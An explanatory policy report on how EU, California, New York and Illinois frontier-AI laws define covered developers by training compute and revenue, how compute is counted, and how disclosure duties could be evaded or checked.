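# Mandatory disclosure of compute, revenue and ownership by frontier AI developers: how it can be evaded and how it can be checked

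## What frontier AI developers must disclose and to whom

The European Union, California, New York and Illinois have each passed a law that imposes safety duties on companies that build the most powerful AI models, which the industry calls frontier models. These duties don't apply to businesses that only use such models, so the laws must define which developers they cover. The EU's test is the amount of computation used to train the model. California and New York use the same measure with a higher threshold, and add the developer's yearly revenue to identify the large companies that owe the heaviest duties. New York also requires those large companies to register with the state and list their owners.

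### Training compute as a legal test

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations that a developer's chips carry out while training a model. It is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). Mondaq's *New York Enacts RAISE Act For AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* mistakenly describes New York's threshold in operations per second, which is a measure of hardware speed.

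The EU threshold is 10^25 FLOP, and the one in California and New York is ten times higher, at 10^26. A leading AI chip of 2023 has a peak speed of about 10^15 operations per second. If a training run achieves 40 percent of that peak (a share known as utilisation), 10^26 operations would take roughly 29,000 chips running for 100 days. At two dollars per chip-hour, that would cost about $140 million.

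Legislatures would rather regulate capability directly, but capability is hard to write into a statute. Testing what a model can do requires a finished model, and the result depends on how hard the tester tries. Compute is a single number that the developer knows roughly in advance, because somebody has to reserve the chips. It also bears some relation to ability. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan et al., 2020) found that a language model's prediction error falls along a smooth curve as training compute grows. Prediction error is less closely related to any particular dangerous skill, and the recitals of the EU AI Act describe compute only as one relevant approximation of a model's capabilities.

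The approximation also becomes less accurate over time, because better methods let developers reach the same ability with less compute. Distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one, can also reduce the compute needed. According to Mondaq's *New York's RAISE Act*, the version of the law that Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025 also covered models distilled from a frontier model, if the compute for them cost more than $5 million. The amended definition in the New York State Senate's published bill text has no such clause.

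### Who must tell whom what

| Law | Who is covered | What goes to an authority | What the developer publishes |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act (model duties since August 2025) | Providers of general-purpose AI models, with stricter duties above 10^25 FLOP | To the European Commission, within two weeks: notice that a model meets the threshold, with the information needed to show it. To the Commission's AI Office: technical documentation on request, and serious incidents | A summary of the training data |
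| California SB 53 (since January 2026) | Frontier developers (above 10^26 operations); more duties for large ones (revenue above $500 million, affiliates included) | To the Office of Emergency Services: critical safety incidents within 15 days. Large developers add regular summaries of the risks from their internal use of models | A transparency report for each new model. Large developers add a safety framework |
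| New York RAISE Act (from 1 January 2027) | The same two groups | To DIGIT, a new state office: critical safety incidents within 72 hours. Large developers add quarterly risk summaries and a disclosure statement with names, addresses, owners and contacts | The same documents as in California |
| Illinois SB 315 (from the start of 2027) | Large AI developers | Safety incidents, on lines similar to California's | A safety framework, with independent audits of compliance |

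Article 52 of the AI Act creates the European duty to notify. The two weeks run from the day the model meets the threshold or the day the provider learns that it will, which may be well before training ends. The notice must include the information necessary to demonstrate that the model meets the threshold, which in practice means the compute figure and some account of how the provider arrived at it. The provider may also argue that its model, exceptionally, poses no systemic risk, the Act's term for the large-scale harm that the most capable models could cause. If the provider doesn't notify the Commission, the Commission may itself designate the model as posing systemic risk once it learns of the model.

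A less prominent duty in the EU AI Act may be more useful to a checker. Annex XI requires providers to keep technical documentation that includes the computation used in training, even for models trained with less than 10^25 FLOP (open-source models without systemic risk are exempt). A provider therefore has to record the figure even when it thinks the figure is too low to matter, and the AI Office can ask to see it.

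California and New York have no equivalent. Their laws are deliberately similar. Davis Polk, a law firm, reports that Governor Hochul approved New York's on condition that amendments bring it closer to California's. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* finds the required frameworks and transparency reports identical. A transparency report gives the developer's website and a way to contact it, along with the model's release date, languages, kinds of output, intended uses and any restrictions on use. A large developer must also summarize its assessments of catastrophic risk. The report doesn't have to include a compute figure, although a developer that publishes the report under these laws in effect admits that the model was trained with more than 10^26 operations.

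The Paypers, a trade publication, describes Illinois's requirements as similar to California's, with the addition of independent safety compliance audits. These audits let someone other than the developer examine its records, at least to check whether it keeps its safety commitments. They do not necessarily check whether the law covers the developer in the first place.

Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains that a company is not a frontier developer if it only uses, licenses or hosts other people's models, or builds applications on them. New York's act also exempts academic research at the state's accredited colleges and universities. It applies to frontier models developed, deployed or operated wholly or partly in New York, wherever the developer has its head office.

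New York's December 2025 text classed a developer as large if it had spent more than $100 million in total on compute for training frontier models. The final amendments, which the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* dates to 27 March 2026, replaced this test with one based on revenue above $500 million in the preceding calendar year, counting affiliates (companies under the same control). A developer's status therefore now depends on revenue, which may not track the activity the law is about as spending on compute does. A young company that has raised billions from investors and sold almost nothing can train a model with more than 10^26 operations and still owe only the basic duties, and a company whose revenue first exceeds $500 million in 2027 becomes a large frontier developer in 2028.

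### Figures that a developer files and figures that it keeps

The New York State Senate's *Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026), the official text of section 1428 of the General Business Law, requires each disclosure statement in the New York register to give the developer's identity and every name under which it does business, its principal address and New York offices, its beneficial owners (the people or entities who ultimately hold the stakes, from 5 percent upward in a private company), and three contacts. It does not require developers to disclose their training compute or revenue.

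Yet compute and revenue determine whether a developer has to file a statement at all. The developer calculates both itself, before any contact with the state, and acts on the result. Nobody else need ever see the calculation. The owners' list, by contrast, is filed with an authority, which can compare it with other evidence and penalise false entries.

Suppose a developer trains its only large model with 1.2 × 10^26 operations but wrongly concludes that it used 0.9 × 10^26. It sends New York no disclosure statement or incident reports, and publishes no transparency report. Its silence hides the true figure without any false document, and would look the same from outside if the developer had known the figure all along.

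An error about revenue harms the public less but still matters. A developer above 10^26 operations that wrongly puts its revenue below $500 million still owes transparency reports and incident reports, but it omits the safety framework, the quarterly risk summaries, the registration and the list of owners. It also seems to be exempt from the Attorney General's fines, which section 1427 provides only against large frontier developers. The state may therefore have to prove both the developer's compute and its revenue before seeking a fine, and it has neither figure on file.

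Section 1428 requires the office to publish a list of the large frontier developers that have filed. The public can infer from this list that each company on it has compute above 10^26 operations and group revenue above $500 million, though not by how much. They can infer very little about an unlisted company, since it may be below a threshold, may have no frontier model in New York, or may not have filed.

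DIGIT could change part of this without new legislation, because the statement must contain "all the information required by the office". If it asked for training compute and revenue, a wrong number would be false information in a disclosure, which carries a daily penalty under section 1428. That penalty does not currently apply to a false figure in a developer's own files, and neither does the act's general ban on misleading statements, which covers only claims about catastrophic risk, its management and the safety framework. However, the change would not affect a developer that has put itself below the threshold, because that developer would not file a statement.

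The penalty clause of section 1428 applies to a person who develops, deploys or operates a "large frontier model" without a current disclosure. The act defines "frontier model" and "large frontier developer", but not "large frontier model". The meaning is easy enough to guess, but a company fighting a penalty for not filing would presumably raise the omission.

### The New York portal and its office

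DIGIT, the Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust, is part of New York's Department of Financial Services, which regulates the state's banks and insurers. Infobae's *Nueva York exigirá a OpenAI y Anthropic informar en 72 horas* (2026) gives 10 November 2026 as the opening date of DIGIT's portal. Large frontier developers must register by 1 January 2027. According to the National Law Review, a developer sets up access, confirms that the person filing has authority to act for it, and submits the disclosure statement. It must renew the statement every two years, or sooner if the model changes owner or the reported information changes materially. A rise in compute or revenue does not by itself trigger an early renewal, because the statute does not require developers to report either figure.

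Outsiders cannot check whether the form goes beyond the statutory list. The portal requires a login, according to Bot Mutiny's unsigned article *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026). It is safest to assume that the form collects what section 1428 lists, and that DIGIT may since have added to it.

The nearest thing to a record of compute and revenue is a coverage memorandum, which the state does not collect. The National Law Review advises developers to prepare one setting out how they classify their model, their computing assumptions, their affiliates' revenue, their connections with New York and any exceptions they rely on. An investigator would request this memorandum first, and it would deserve more trust if it was written before the training run than if it was written after an inquiry began. The publication's advice is not binding, however,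 and the act's five-year retention requirement covers only information that a developer has redacted from a published document.

The office is new and small. In September 2026, WRFA's *AI Developers Required To Register With NYS, Follow Strict Guidelines* reported that its first full-time hire was Marc Gilman, deputy director for the RAISE Act, that more staff would follow, and that existing department employees were already working on the law. A new research centre at Binghamton University, backed by $55 million in donations and capital, will help DIGIT review the safety frameworks that companies submit, so this check too depends on companies submitting them. The Paypers reports that the state may take action against companies that do not register, but that a spokesperson declined to explain how.

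Registered developers will have a financial reason to want the register complete. Section 1428 charges the cost of administering the act to large frontier developers in pro rata shares, so each company that stays off the register raises the others' shares. Registered developers also know the industry better than any regulator does.

### Federal reporting and the attempt to override the states

For a little over a year, the US federal government also imposed a reporting duty on AI companies. Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed on 30 October 2023, directed the Commerce Department to require reports under the Defense Production Act, a Korean War-era law on industrial supply. The duty covered any company that was developing, or intended to develop, a model trained with more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. The company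 had to report its current and planned training, who owned and held the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), how it protected them, and the results of its safety tests.

The order also required anyone who acquired, built or possessed a very large computing cluster, a group of chips networked to work on one task, to report its existence, location and total computing power. If the cluster's holder was not the developer, the government could therefore learn about the hardware even when the developer failed to report its training. The California and New York statutes do not require cluster holders to report.

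In September 2024 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security proposed a rule to make the reports quarterly. It never issued a final version, and President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025. By the autumn of 2026 no federal requirement had replaced it, and developers' duties in the United States came from state law.

On 11 December 2025 Trump signed an order directing federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that stand in the way of a "minimally burdensome national standard". An executive order cannot override a state statute. That takes an Act of Congress or a court ruling, and in July 2025 the Senate had voted 99 to 1 to strike a proposed moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. New York's Attorney General still announced an AI enforcement unit on 17 November 2026, a week after the portal opened, and later guidance in the National Law Review still gives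 1 January as the deadline for developers to register. As of December 2026, the order is a threat of litigation against the state laws, and developers have to plan on complying with them. Anyone relying on a particular duty should first check for a recent judgment or federal statute.

New York's act lets DIGIT accept compliance with an equivalent federal rule in place of the 72-hour incident report. The act has no similar provision for the disclosure statement, so a developer that reported every incident to the federal government would still have to disclose its owners to New York.

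### Avoidance, favourable estimates, false statements and failure to file

A developer can evade these duties in several ways, which call for different responses. A company with revenue well above $500 million might, for example, plan a training run of 1.1 × 10^26 operations, slightly above the threshold in California and New York.

A developer can lawfully avoid the disclosure duties by stopping training at 0.9 × 10^26 operations, just below the threshold, or by building its product on another company's model. It has hidden nothing, so there is nothing to discover, but it gives up the larger model. Where compute tracks capability, the public loses nothing, because the threshold has worked as intended. The threshold fails when a developer uses less compute but keeps the capability, as distillation may allow. The remedy then is a better rule, since there is no offence to investigate.

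A company can also run the training as planned and choose assumptions that lower its compute estimate. If it calculates the total from the speed of its chips, and assumes 35 percent utilisation where 40 percent is the better guess, 1.1 × 10^26 becomes 0.96 × 10^26 and the model is no longer a frontier model on paper. It can lower its reported revenue in a similar way, for instance through its choice of which related companies count as affiliates. A low estimate gives the company the same benefits as avoidance and lets it keep the model. It also gives the company a defence, because a reasonable engineer or accountant might make any one of the assumptions. Whether the estimate is honest judgement or concealment depends on what the company knew when it chose the number, so a memorandum from the time is very important evidence.

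A company too well known to stay off the register might file a false disclosure to hide one fact, such as the identity of an investor. Filing puts the company on the public list and lets it appear to comply while it operates in New York, but it also creates a record of a specific claim that a bank record or a former employee can contradict. The law's ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk excuses those that were reasonable and made in good faith, but its penalty clause for false information in a disclosure has no such exception. In the EU, a false compute figure can be contradicted in the same way, because the notification has to contain the figure.

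Finally, the company can train the model and file nothing, even though it knows it is covered. This benefits the company most, because it avoids the framework, the quarterly summaries, the owners' list and its share of DIGIT's costs, and leaves no statement for anyone to test. Before the state can act, it must find out that the training run took place and then establish its size.

OpenAI and Anthropic, which The Paypers names as companies that must register, could hardly avoid doing so, because their models and sales are too public. A developer whose computing is hidden or beyond regulators' reach could more realistically avoid it. Eden (2026), in *New York's RAISE Act*, considers a Chinese developer that has no presence in the United States but whose model New Yorkers can use, and concludes that the Attorney General would have no practical means of obtaining its records or collecting a penalty.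 Eden wrote in January 2026, before Hochul signed the final amendments, but the registration duty they contain still works only if a developer chooses to file or has something to lose in the United States.

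## How training compute is counted

Of the laws that use a compute threshold, only the EU AI Act comes with official instructions for calculating training compute. They are in an annex to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025). The guidelines don't bind developers, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can settle what the Act means. But the Commission alone enforces the Act's obligations for general-purpose AI models and intends to apply its own interpretation, so a developer that counts differently should be ready to explain why.

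The Commission approved the text of the guidelines on 18 July 2025. Artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models* (2025) says formal adoption had to wait for translations, and an academic summary, BioDiritto's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for providers of general-purpose AI* (2025), dates the adoption to November 2025. The counting rules do not appear to have been amended since. The Commission's download page, *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), mentions no amendment. Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026) gives two other dates for the guidelines, 28 April and 18 July 2026, but reports no change in how developers count. It also lists no change to compute thresholds among the amendments to the Act that took effect in July 2026. The Commission can still adjust the 10^25 threshold itself through a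 delegated act, a form of secondary legislation.

### Two ways to estimate the figure

Developers may use any method that is accurate enough, and the annex describes two. The hardware method starts from the chips. The developer multiplies the number of chips (N) by the seconds they ran (L), their peak speed in operations per second (H) and their average utilisation (U):

C = N × L × H × U

If the number of chips changes during the run, the developer applies the formula to each period and adds the results. If the run uses several types of chip, H is an average weighted by the number of each.

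The architecture method starts from the model. A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each training token the chips carry out a forward pass, which produces the model's prediction, and a backward pass, which works out how to adjust the model's parameters (its weights). The forward pass takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition, and the backward pass takes about four. With P parameters and D tokens, the total is therefore approximately:

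C = 6 × P × D

Generating text needs only forward passes, so it takes about 2 × P × D operations. In both cases D is the number of tokens processed, counting repeated data every time. In one of the Commission's examples, a model went through 61 billion tokens 164 times, which counts as about 10 trillion tokens.

### One run counted both ways

Suppose a developer trains a model with 100 billion parameters on 13.4 trillion tokens. The architecture method gives 6 × (100 × 10^9) × (13.4 × 10^12), or 8.0 × 10^24 FLOP. The run uses 4,000 chips for 58 days, or about 5.0 million seconds, and each chip achieves 40 percent of its peak speed of 10^15 operations per second. The hardware method gives 4,000 × (5.0 × 10^6) × 10^15 × 0.4, which is also 8.0 × 10^24 FLOP.

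The two results agree, but they may not be independent. Engineers commonly calculate utilisation by dividing the architecture figure by the maximum number of operations the chips could have performed, which in this run was 2.0 × 10^25. If a developer puts the resulting 40 percent into the hardware formula, it just gets the architecture figure back. The hardware method adds evidence only if the utilisation figure comes from another source.

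Without a measured figure, the developer has to assume one. The Commission assumes 50 percent in its worked examples. At 50 percent, the same chips and days give 1.002 × 10^25 FLOP, just over the EU threshold.

The architecture formula suits dense models, which use all their parameters for every token. Many large models are instead mixtures of experts, which use only a small share of their parameters for any one token. If a model has a trillion parameters and uses 50 billion at a time, putting the full trillion into the formula overstates its compute twentyfold. The Commission's April draft, *Targeted consultation in preparation of the Commission Guidelines to clarify the scope* (2025), defined P as the number of parameters active in each pass. The July text defines it as the total number, but offers the formula only for some dense models. Developers of other models have to multiply the number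 of passes by the operations in each pass, which gives much the same result as using the active parameters.

The formula also leaves out the work of relating tokens to one another, which grows with the length of the training passages. The Commission therefore limits the formula to "large" models, those with many more parameters than a twelfth of the number of tokens in the input. Practically every language model passes this test as written. Kaplan and colleagues, whose 2020 paper on scaling laws the Commission cites for the formula, compared the input length with the model's width, which is far smaller than its parameter count. By their calculation, training a model with a width of 16,000 on passages of 192,000 tokens takes about twice as much compute as 6 × P × D. Most pre-training (the long first stage, on general data) uses much shorter passages, but a developer that trains heavily on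 long documents should not rely on the formula.

Number formats can distort the hardware figure. A chip that performs 10^15 operations per second on 16-bit numbers typically performs twice as many on 8-bit numbers. The Commission counts every operation equally, whatever its precision, so H should be the peak speed for the format in use. The April draft specified an average across formats as well as chip types, but the July text mentions only chip types. A developer that trains in 8-bit numbers but multiplies the 16-bit peak by a typical utilisation could unknowingly report half the true figure.

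Recomputation has the opposite effect. To save memory, developers often discard the intermediate results of the forward pass and recalculate them during the backward pass. Repeating the whole forward pass raises the work from six operations per parameter per token to eight. The Commission lets developers leave the repeated work out of the count, so the example run would still count as 8.0 × 10^24 operations even if its chips had performed 1.07 × 10^25. Anyone comparing a declared figure with chip records has to allow for this difference.

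### What goes into the total

The threshold in Article 51 of the AI Act applies to the "cumulative" computation used in training. As a general rule, the Commission says developers should count all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities. It gives examples of what to count and what to exclude, and warns that the list of exclusions may change with the technology.

| Use of compute | Counts towards 10^25? | Detail |
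|---|---|---|
| Pre-training and fine-tuning | Yes | Covers all compute that directly contributes to updating the model's parameters |
| Generating synthetic data that is not publicly accessible | Yes | Includes samples that the developer discards |
| Training earlier models whose weights the developer merges, averages or starts from | Yes | Adds the compute behind the reused weights |
| Generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible | No | Such data may be indistinguishable from other public data |
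| Training a parent model for distillation | No | Applies even if parent and student are the same model |
| Training reward models and value functions | No | These auxiliary models help to score another model's output during training |
| Evaluations and red-teaming (testing a model by attacking it) | No | Applies to purely diagnostic work that does not improve the model |
| Exploratory research and failed synthetic-data experiments | No | These help only through the lessons that people learn from them |
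| Recomputing intermediate results | No | Saves memory |

The compute used to generate discarded data sometimes counts and sometimes doesn't. If a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10, it counts the compute for all 100, because it needed them all to find the 10. If it generates 100, decides that the method doesn't work and discards them all, it counts none. A developer that tries five methods and keeps part of the output from one has to decide how much of the work was selection and how much was failed experiment, and two honest engineers could reach quite different totals.

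The Commission also uses a narrower definition of training compute for models without systemic risk, which covers only the compute that directly contributes to parameter updates. One model can therefore have two correct figures. A reported figure of 8.0 × 10^24 FLOP does not establish that a model is below the 10^25 threshold, because it may leave out the compute used to generate private synthetic data, which the threshold test includes. A checker should ask which definition the developer used.

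Developers must estimate the cumulative total before the main pre-training run begins. If the estimate is below the threshold, they must keep monitoring their compute throughout the model's life, including after release. Any further development by the same company counts as work on the same model, so a developer doesn't restart the count by releasing an update under a new name. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a law firm's comparison of the draft and final texts, shows that a large enough modification by the original developer could have created a new model under the draft, but can't under the final text.

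Another company that modifies the model is treated differently. It becomes responsible for the modified model as a provider if its changes use more than a third of the compute used for the original. Suppose it adds 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP of training to another developer's model that took 8.0 × 10^24 FLOP. The combined model has taken 1.05 × 10^25 FLOP, but the addition is less than a third of the original, so under this test neither company has to notify the Commission. The test is only a rough guide to whether the changes significantly affect the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk, and a small amount of well-chosen training might do that.

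### Distilled and quantised models

Suppose a developer trains a large model with 5 × 10^25 FLOP and uses its outputs to train a smaller one with 5 × 10^24 FLOP. Under the July text, the smaller model's total includes the 5 × 10^24 FLOP and, if the outputs are private, the compute used to generate them. It excludes the 5 × 10^25 FLOP used to train the large model.

Paragraph 122 of the guidelines lists compute used to train parent models among the things that developers need not include. *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025), a post by DLA Piper lawyers on the firm's blog, Technology's Legal Edge, contradicts this for distillation. It says that distilled and quantised versions of a model must take into account the compute used to create the original.

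DLA Piper's reading works better for quantisation, which stores a model's weights with less precision. A quantised model is built from the original's weights, and paragraph 121 counts the compute used to produce weights that a developer reuses. The same reasoning applies to a distilled model that starts with some of its parent's weights.

A distilled model may still face the stricter duties even if its own compute total is low. The Commission defines a model's lifecycle broadly because distillation, quantisation and merging make it hard to tell where one model ends and another begins. BioDiritto interprets this to mean that a version distilled by the same provider is generally part of the original model's lifecycle. If so, the small model in the example would share the original's classification despite its own total of 5 × 10^24. The Commission doesn't explicitly apply the rule to distilled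 models, and the argument doesn't work when a different company distils the model on its own account.

### Reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks, a program or another model scores the attempts, and the developer adjusts the weights to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. The April draft named one form, reinforcement learning from human feedback, as an activity that counts towards training compute. It also described pre-training as the "vast majority" of the compute used for the most advanced models. Reinforcement learning has since become a large part of training, but the July annex doesn't mention it by name.

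The general rules cover most of the compute used in reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning updates the model's parameters, so the compute for those updates counts. A model also generates attempts at tasks for use in training. If these attempts are private, the rule on synthetic data should cover the compute used to generate them, including those the developer discards.

Compute used after pre-training can determine whether a model crosses the threshold. Suppose the 100-billion-parameter model in the earlier example generates 10 trillion tokens of attempts, and the developer trains on half of them. Generating the attempts takes 2 × P × D, or 2 × 10^24 FLOP, and training on 5 trillion tokens takes another 3 × 10^24. The total rises from 8.0 × 10^24 to 1.3 × 10^25. A developer that left out the generation would report 1.1 × 10^25, and one that counted only pre-training would report 8.0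 × 10^24, which is below the threshold.

Chips usually achieve lower utilisation when they generate text one token at a time than when they train on existing text. A developer using the hardware method should therefore estimate the compute for each stage separately and add the results, because applying one utilisation figure to both stages may make either estimate badly wrong.

The annex is less clear about scoring. It excludes the compute used to train a reward model but doesn't mention the compute used to run it on trillions of tokens. That compute should probably count under the general rule, since the scores help make the model more capable. The exclusion also applies "whether or not the auxiliary model coincides with the concerned model". Some developers train one network both to act and to estimate its own chances of success, so that a single update serves both purposes. A developer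 could then argue that the exclusion removes compute that the rule on parameter updates includes. The better reading is that this compute counts, because the Commission's instruction to include parameter updates has no exceptions.

### Synthetic data and the dispute over tracking it

The compute used to generate synthetic data can put a model over the threshold. Suppose the training text for the earlier run of 8 × 10^24 FLOP included 10 trillion private tokens from another model with 200 billion parameters. Generating them took 2 × (200 × 10^9) × (10 × 10^12), or 4 × 10^24 FLOP, which brings the total to 1.2 × 10^25. If the same tokens were publicly accessible, the compute used to generate them would not count and the total would be 8 × 10^24, even though the model would be the same.

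The calculation uses the number of tokens generated, which may be much larger than the number kept. If the 10 trillion tokens were the best tenth of 100 trillion, generating all 100 trillion took 4 × 10^25 FLOP, which is four times the threshold before any training. The Commission doesn't specify who must have made data public, or when, for it to count as public.

*Key concerns with the General-Purpose AI Guidelines under the EU AI Act*, an unsigned position paper in the German parliament's lobby register, responded to the April draft by asking the Commission to drop this requirement. Its requests about companies' own model platforms suggest that it came from a business that runs one. The paper argues that the compute used to generate synthetic data has no direct connection with the data in the final training mixture, because a developer is unlikely to use a whole generated dataset. It adds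 that isolating the compute behind the portions used is technically infeasible.

The Commission kept the requirement, but the July rule resolves much of the objection. A developer counts the discarded samples too, so it doesn't have to trace compute to the portions it used. For data from its own models, it needs only the size of the generating model and the number of tokens generated, both of which it can log. The position paper itself defends compute as a measure, calling it "readily trackable" because developers must already track it to work out their energy use.

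The objection is stronger when the data come from someone else. A developer that buys a dataset may not know how many samples the seller rejected, and one that generates text with another company's model may not know how many parameters that model has. In the example, a generating model of 100 billion parameters would bring the total to 1.0 × 10^25, which is at the threshold but not over it, while one of 400 billion would bring it to 1.6 × 10^25. The European Commission's April draft accepted reasonable estimates in such cases if the developer documented its method. The July text has no special rule for bought data, only its general margin of error.

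### The 30 percent margin

The April draft presumed approximations to be valid if they changed the result by less than 5 percent. The July text requires an estimate that is accurate, in the developer's best judgement, to within 30 percent of the reported figure. Developers must also document their method, assumptions and uncertainties. The wider margin makes sense because developers must first produce the figure before training begins, when they can't know exactly how the run will go.

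It also makes a figure just below the threshold hard to interpret. If a developer reports 8 × 10^24, the true figure could be anywhere from 5.6 × 10^24 to 1.04 × 10^25, and the top of that range is over the threshold. Any reported figure from about 7.7 × 10^24 upward has a range that crosses the threshold in this way. At the extreme, a developer could report 1.0 × 10^25, which doesn't exceed the threshold, for a model that took 1.3 × 10^25.

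The margin is wide enough to bring the total in the synthetic-data example below the threshold. A developer whose true total is 1.2 × 10^25 could count the private data, make an honest error elsewhere and report 9.3 × 10^24. The Commission tells developers to compare their estimate with the threshold, and doesn't ask them to notify it merely because the top of their range exceeds the threshold.

The margin is a tolerance for error and does not raise the legal threshold to 1.3 × 10^25. A developer that believes its total is 1.04 × 10^25 can't report 8 × 10^24 just because the difference is within 30 percent, since the lower figure would not be its best judgement. Proof of what it believed would have to come from its record of assumptions, which might, for example, show several estimates and the reason for choosing the lowest.

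### New York's two-sentence definition

New York's law has no such annex. Its definition sets the threshold at 10^26 integer or floating-point operations, including those used for the original training run and for any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification that the developer makes to an earlier foundation model. California's definition follows the same pattern.

This wording is clearer than the EU's because it names reinforcement learning and counts integer operations, whereas the AI Act's unit covers only floating-point operations. But it doesn't prescribe a calculation method or margin of error, and it doesn't mention synthetic data, merged weights or parent models.

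Suppose a developer uses ten times as much compute as in the synthetic-data example, with 8 × 10^25 operations for training and 4 × 10^25 for generating private data. The EU method counts both, for a total of 1.2 × 10^26. In New York, the developer could argue that generating data comes before the "original training run", so the total is only 8 × 10^25. The state could reply that the data were made for that run, and that the definition lists some things the total includes but doesn't limit the total to them. The developer would be a frontier developer under the state's reading but would owe no duties under its own.

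New York's test has no margin for error and depends on the computing power actually used, so an honest underestimate does not exempt a developer, though it may affect how a court sees the failure to comply. If a developer applies the EU annex in its coverage memorandum and records where it departs from it, an investigator can at least repeat the calculation.

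## Staying below a compute threshold by lawful means

A developer can gain some of the benefits of a large training run while keeping the compute that the law counts below the threshold. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) examines four ways to do this: fine-tuning an existing model, enlarging a smaller one, using one model to train another, and applying more compute when people use the model. All four are lawful, and developers adopt them mainly to save money or improve their products. The paper names no developer that has used them to avoid a threshold. It was written while Executive Order 14110 was in force, and state laws passed since then have closed some of the gaps it describes.

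### Fine-tuning and model expansion

Fine-tuning continues the training of a finished model on specially chosen data. It usually takes less than 1 percent of the original compute and mostly sharpens abilities the model already has. But a developer could train a model with 0.8 × 10^26 operations, add 0.4 × 10^26 of general training and call the second stage fine-tuning. Each stage would be below 10^26, and the executive order didn't specify whether to add them together. The EU's count does add them. *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), a comparison of the two state laws by the law firm Cooley, points out that California's and New York's definitions do too.

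Pistillo and Villalobos proposed counting fine-tuning only if it exceeds 15 percent of the original compute. They derived the figure from a scaling law in Hoffmann and colleagues' *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022). Under that law, reducing a model's prediction error by 2 percent, which is enough to distinguish from chance, takes 14.4 percent more compute (0.98^(−1/0.15) = 1.144). But the law describes training on general data, and well-chosen data can improve a model more with less compute. Pistillo and Villalobos themselves cite a method that greatly improved performance on some tasks with 0.1 to 1 percent of the original compute. Neither state adopted the 15 percent allowance.

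Model expansion adds untrained parameters to a trained model and then trains the enlarged model, which learns faster than a model of the same size trained from scratch. Pistillo and Villalobos put the saving at 20 to 76 percent, depending on the technique. The 76 percent figure comes from an image-recognition model. The same technique saved 39 percent on one language model and 60 percent on another. Both language models had only about a hundred million parameters, roughly a thousandth the size of the 100-billion-parameter models that now come near the EU threshold. The percentages may not hold at that scale.

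Developers can't use expansion to hide the smaller model's compute, because both the EU and New York count it. But expansion can still reduce the total compute used. If it halves the compute for a model that would otherwise have taken 1.2 × 10^26 operations, the total is 0.6 × 10^26, and no current law requires the developer to count the operations it avoided.

### Distillation and other ways to reuse a model

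In distillation, a smaller model, called the student, learns from a stronger one, called the teacher. Two related methods come from reinforcement learning. In kickstarting, trained models demonstrate tasks to a new one, which may eventually surpass them. In reincarnation, the developer uses what an earlier model learned to speed up the training of its successor.

Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that reuse can cut training compute by up to about ten times. The evidence behind this figure is mixed:

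| Experiment | Reported result | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| TinyBERT | 7.5 times smaller than its teacher | Number of parameters |
| DistilBERT | 40 percent smaller than its teacher | Number of parameters |
| MiniMA | 50 times less compute | Student's compute compared with its teacher's |
| MiniLLM | 60 percent less compute | Compute for the same performance as models trained without distillation |
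| Kickstarting | 9.6 times fewer steps | Training steps needed to match a model trained from scratch |
| Reincarnation | 10 to 15 times less compute to match the earlier model, 2 to 5 times less to surpass it | Compute for equal or better performance |

A student model ten times smaller than its teacher doesn't necessarily represent a tenfold saving in compute, because it may also be less capable. The MiniLLM result is the most relevant to a language model under a compute threshold because it holds performance constant. Its 60 percent saving is a factor of only 2.5. Pistillo and Villalobos acknowledge that their estimates come from experiments that weren't designed to measure such savings.

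These figures also exclude the compute used to train the teacher. Distillation therefore saves compute overall only if the teacher already exists, either because the developer trained it for another purpose or because it belongs to another company.

Later work treats distillation as a growing problem for thresholds but gives no better estimate of how much compute it saves. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) argues that distillation separates the abilities a company can deploy from the original training run, because smaller models inherit much of the larger model's performance. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns that distillation and reuse may keep capable models below the thresholds, citing Pistillo and Villalobos for the claim.

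### Moving compute from training to use

Running a trained model to answer a request is called inference. A developer can improve the answers by using more compute on each one, for example by letting the model reason at length or by generating many answers and choosing the best. A model trained with less compute can then match one trained with more.

Pistillo and Villalobos measure extra inference compute against a baseline, which is the compute needed to generate one token with a model whose size and training data are balanced most efficiently. This baseline grows roughly with the square root of training compute, and is about 10^11 operations for a model trained with 10^24. They estimate that using 100 to 1,000 times the baseline can reduce the training compute needed by a factor of about 100. The gains then usually level off, except in mathematics and coding, where using 100,000 to 1,000,000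 times the baseline can reduce training compute by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000.

Much of this evidence comes from generating many answers and keeping the best. That works well when a program can check the answers, as it can with code, and less well when it is hard to tell which answer is right. The paper's worked example also describes an increase in inference compute from 10^11 to 10^15 operations as three orders of magnitude (factors of ten), when it is four. The example is only illustrative, but a drafter shouldn't copy its numbers into a rule.

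Cost also limits this method. A 1,000-token answer from a model with 100 billion parameters takes about 2 × 10^14 operations, or half a second on a chip that achieves 4 × 10^14 operations per second. At two dollars per chip-hour, that costs about 0.03 cents. Using a thousand times as much compute raises the cost to 28 cents. The cost would be higher in practice, because chips typically run at lower utilisation when generating text. This is too expensive for a free chatbot, but a company with a valuable engineering problem could easily afford it, as could someone who wanted help with a single dangerous task.

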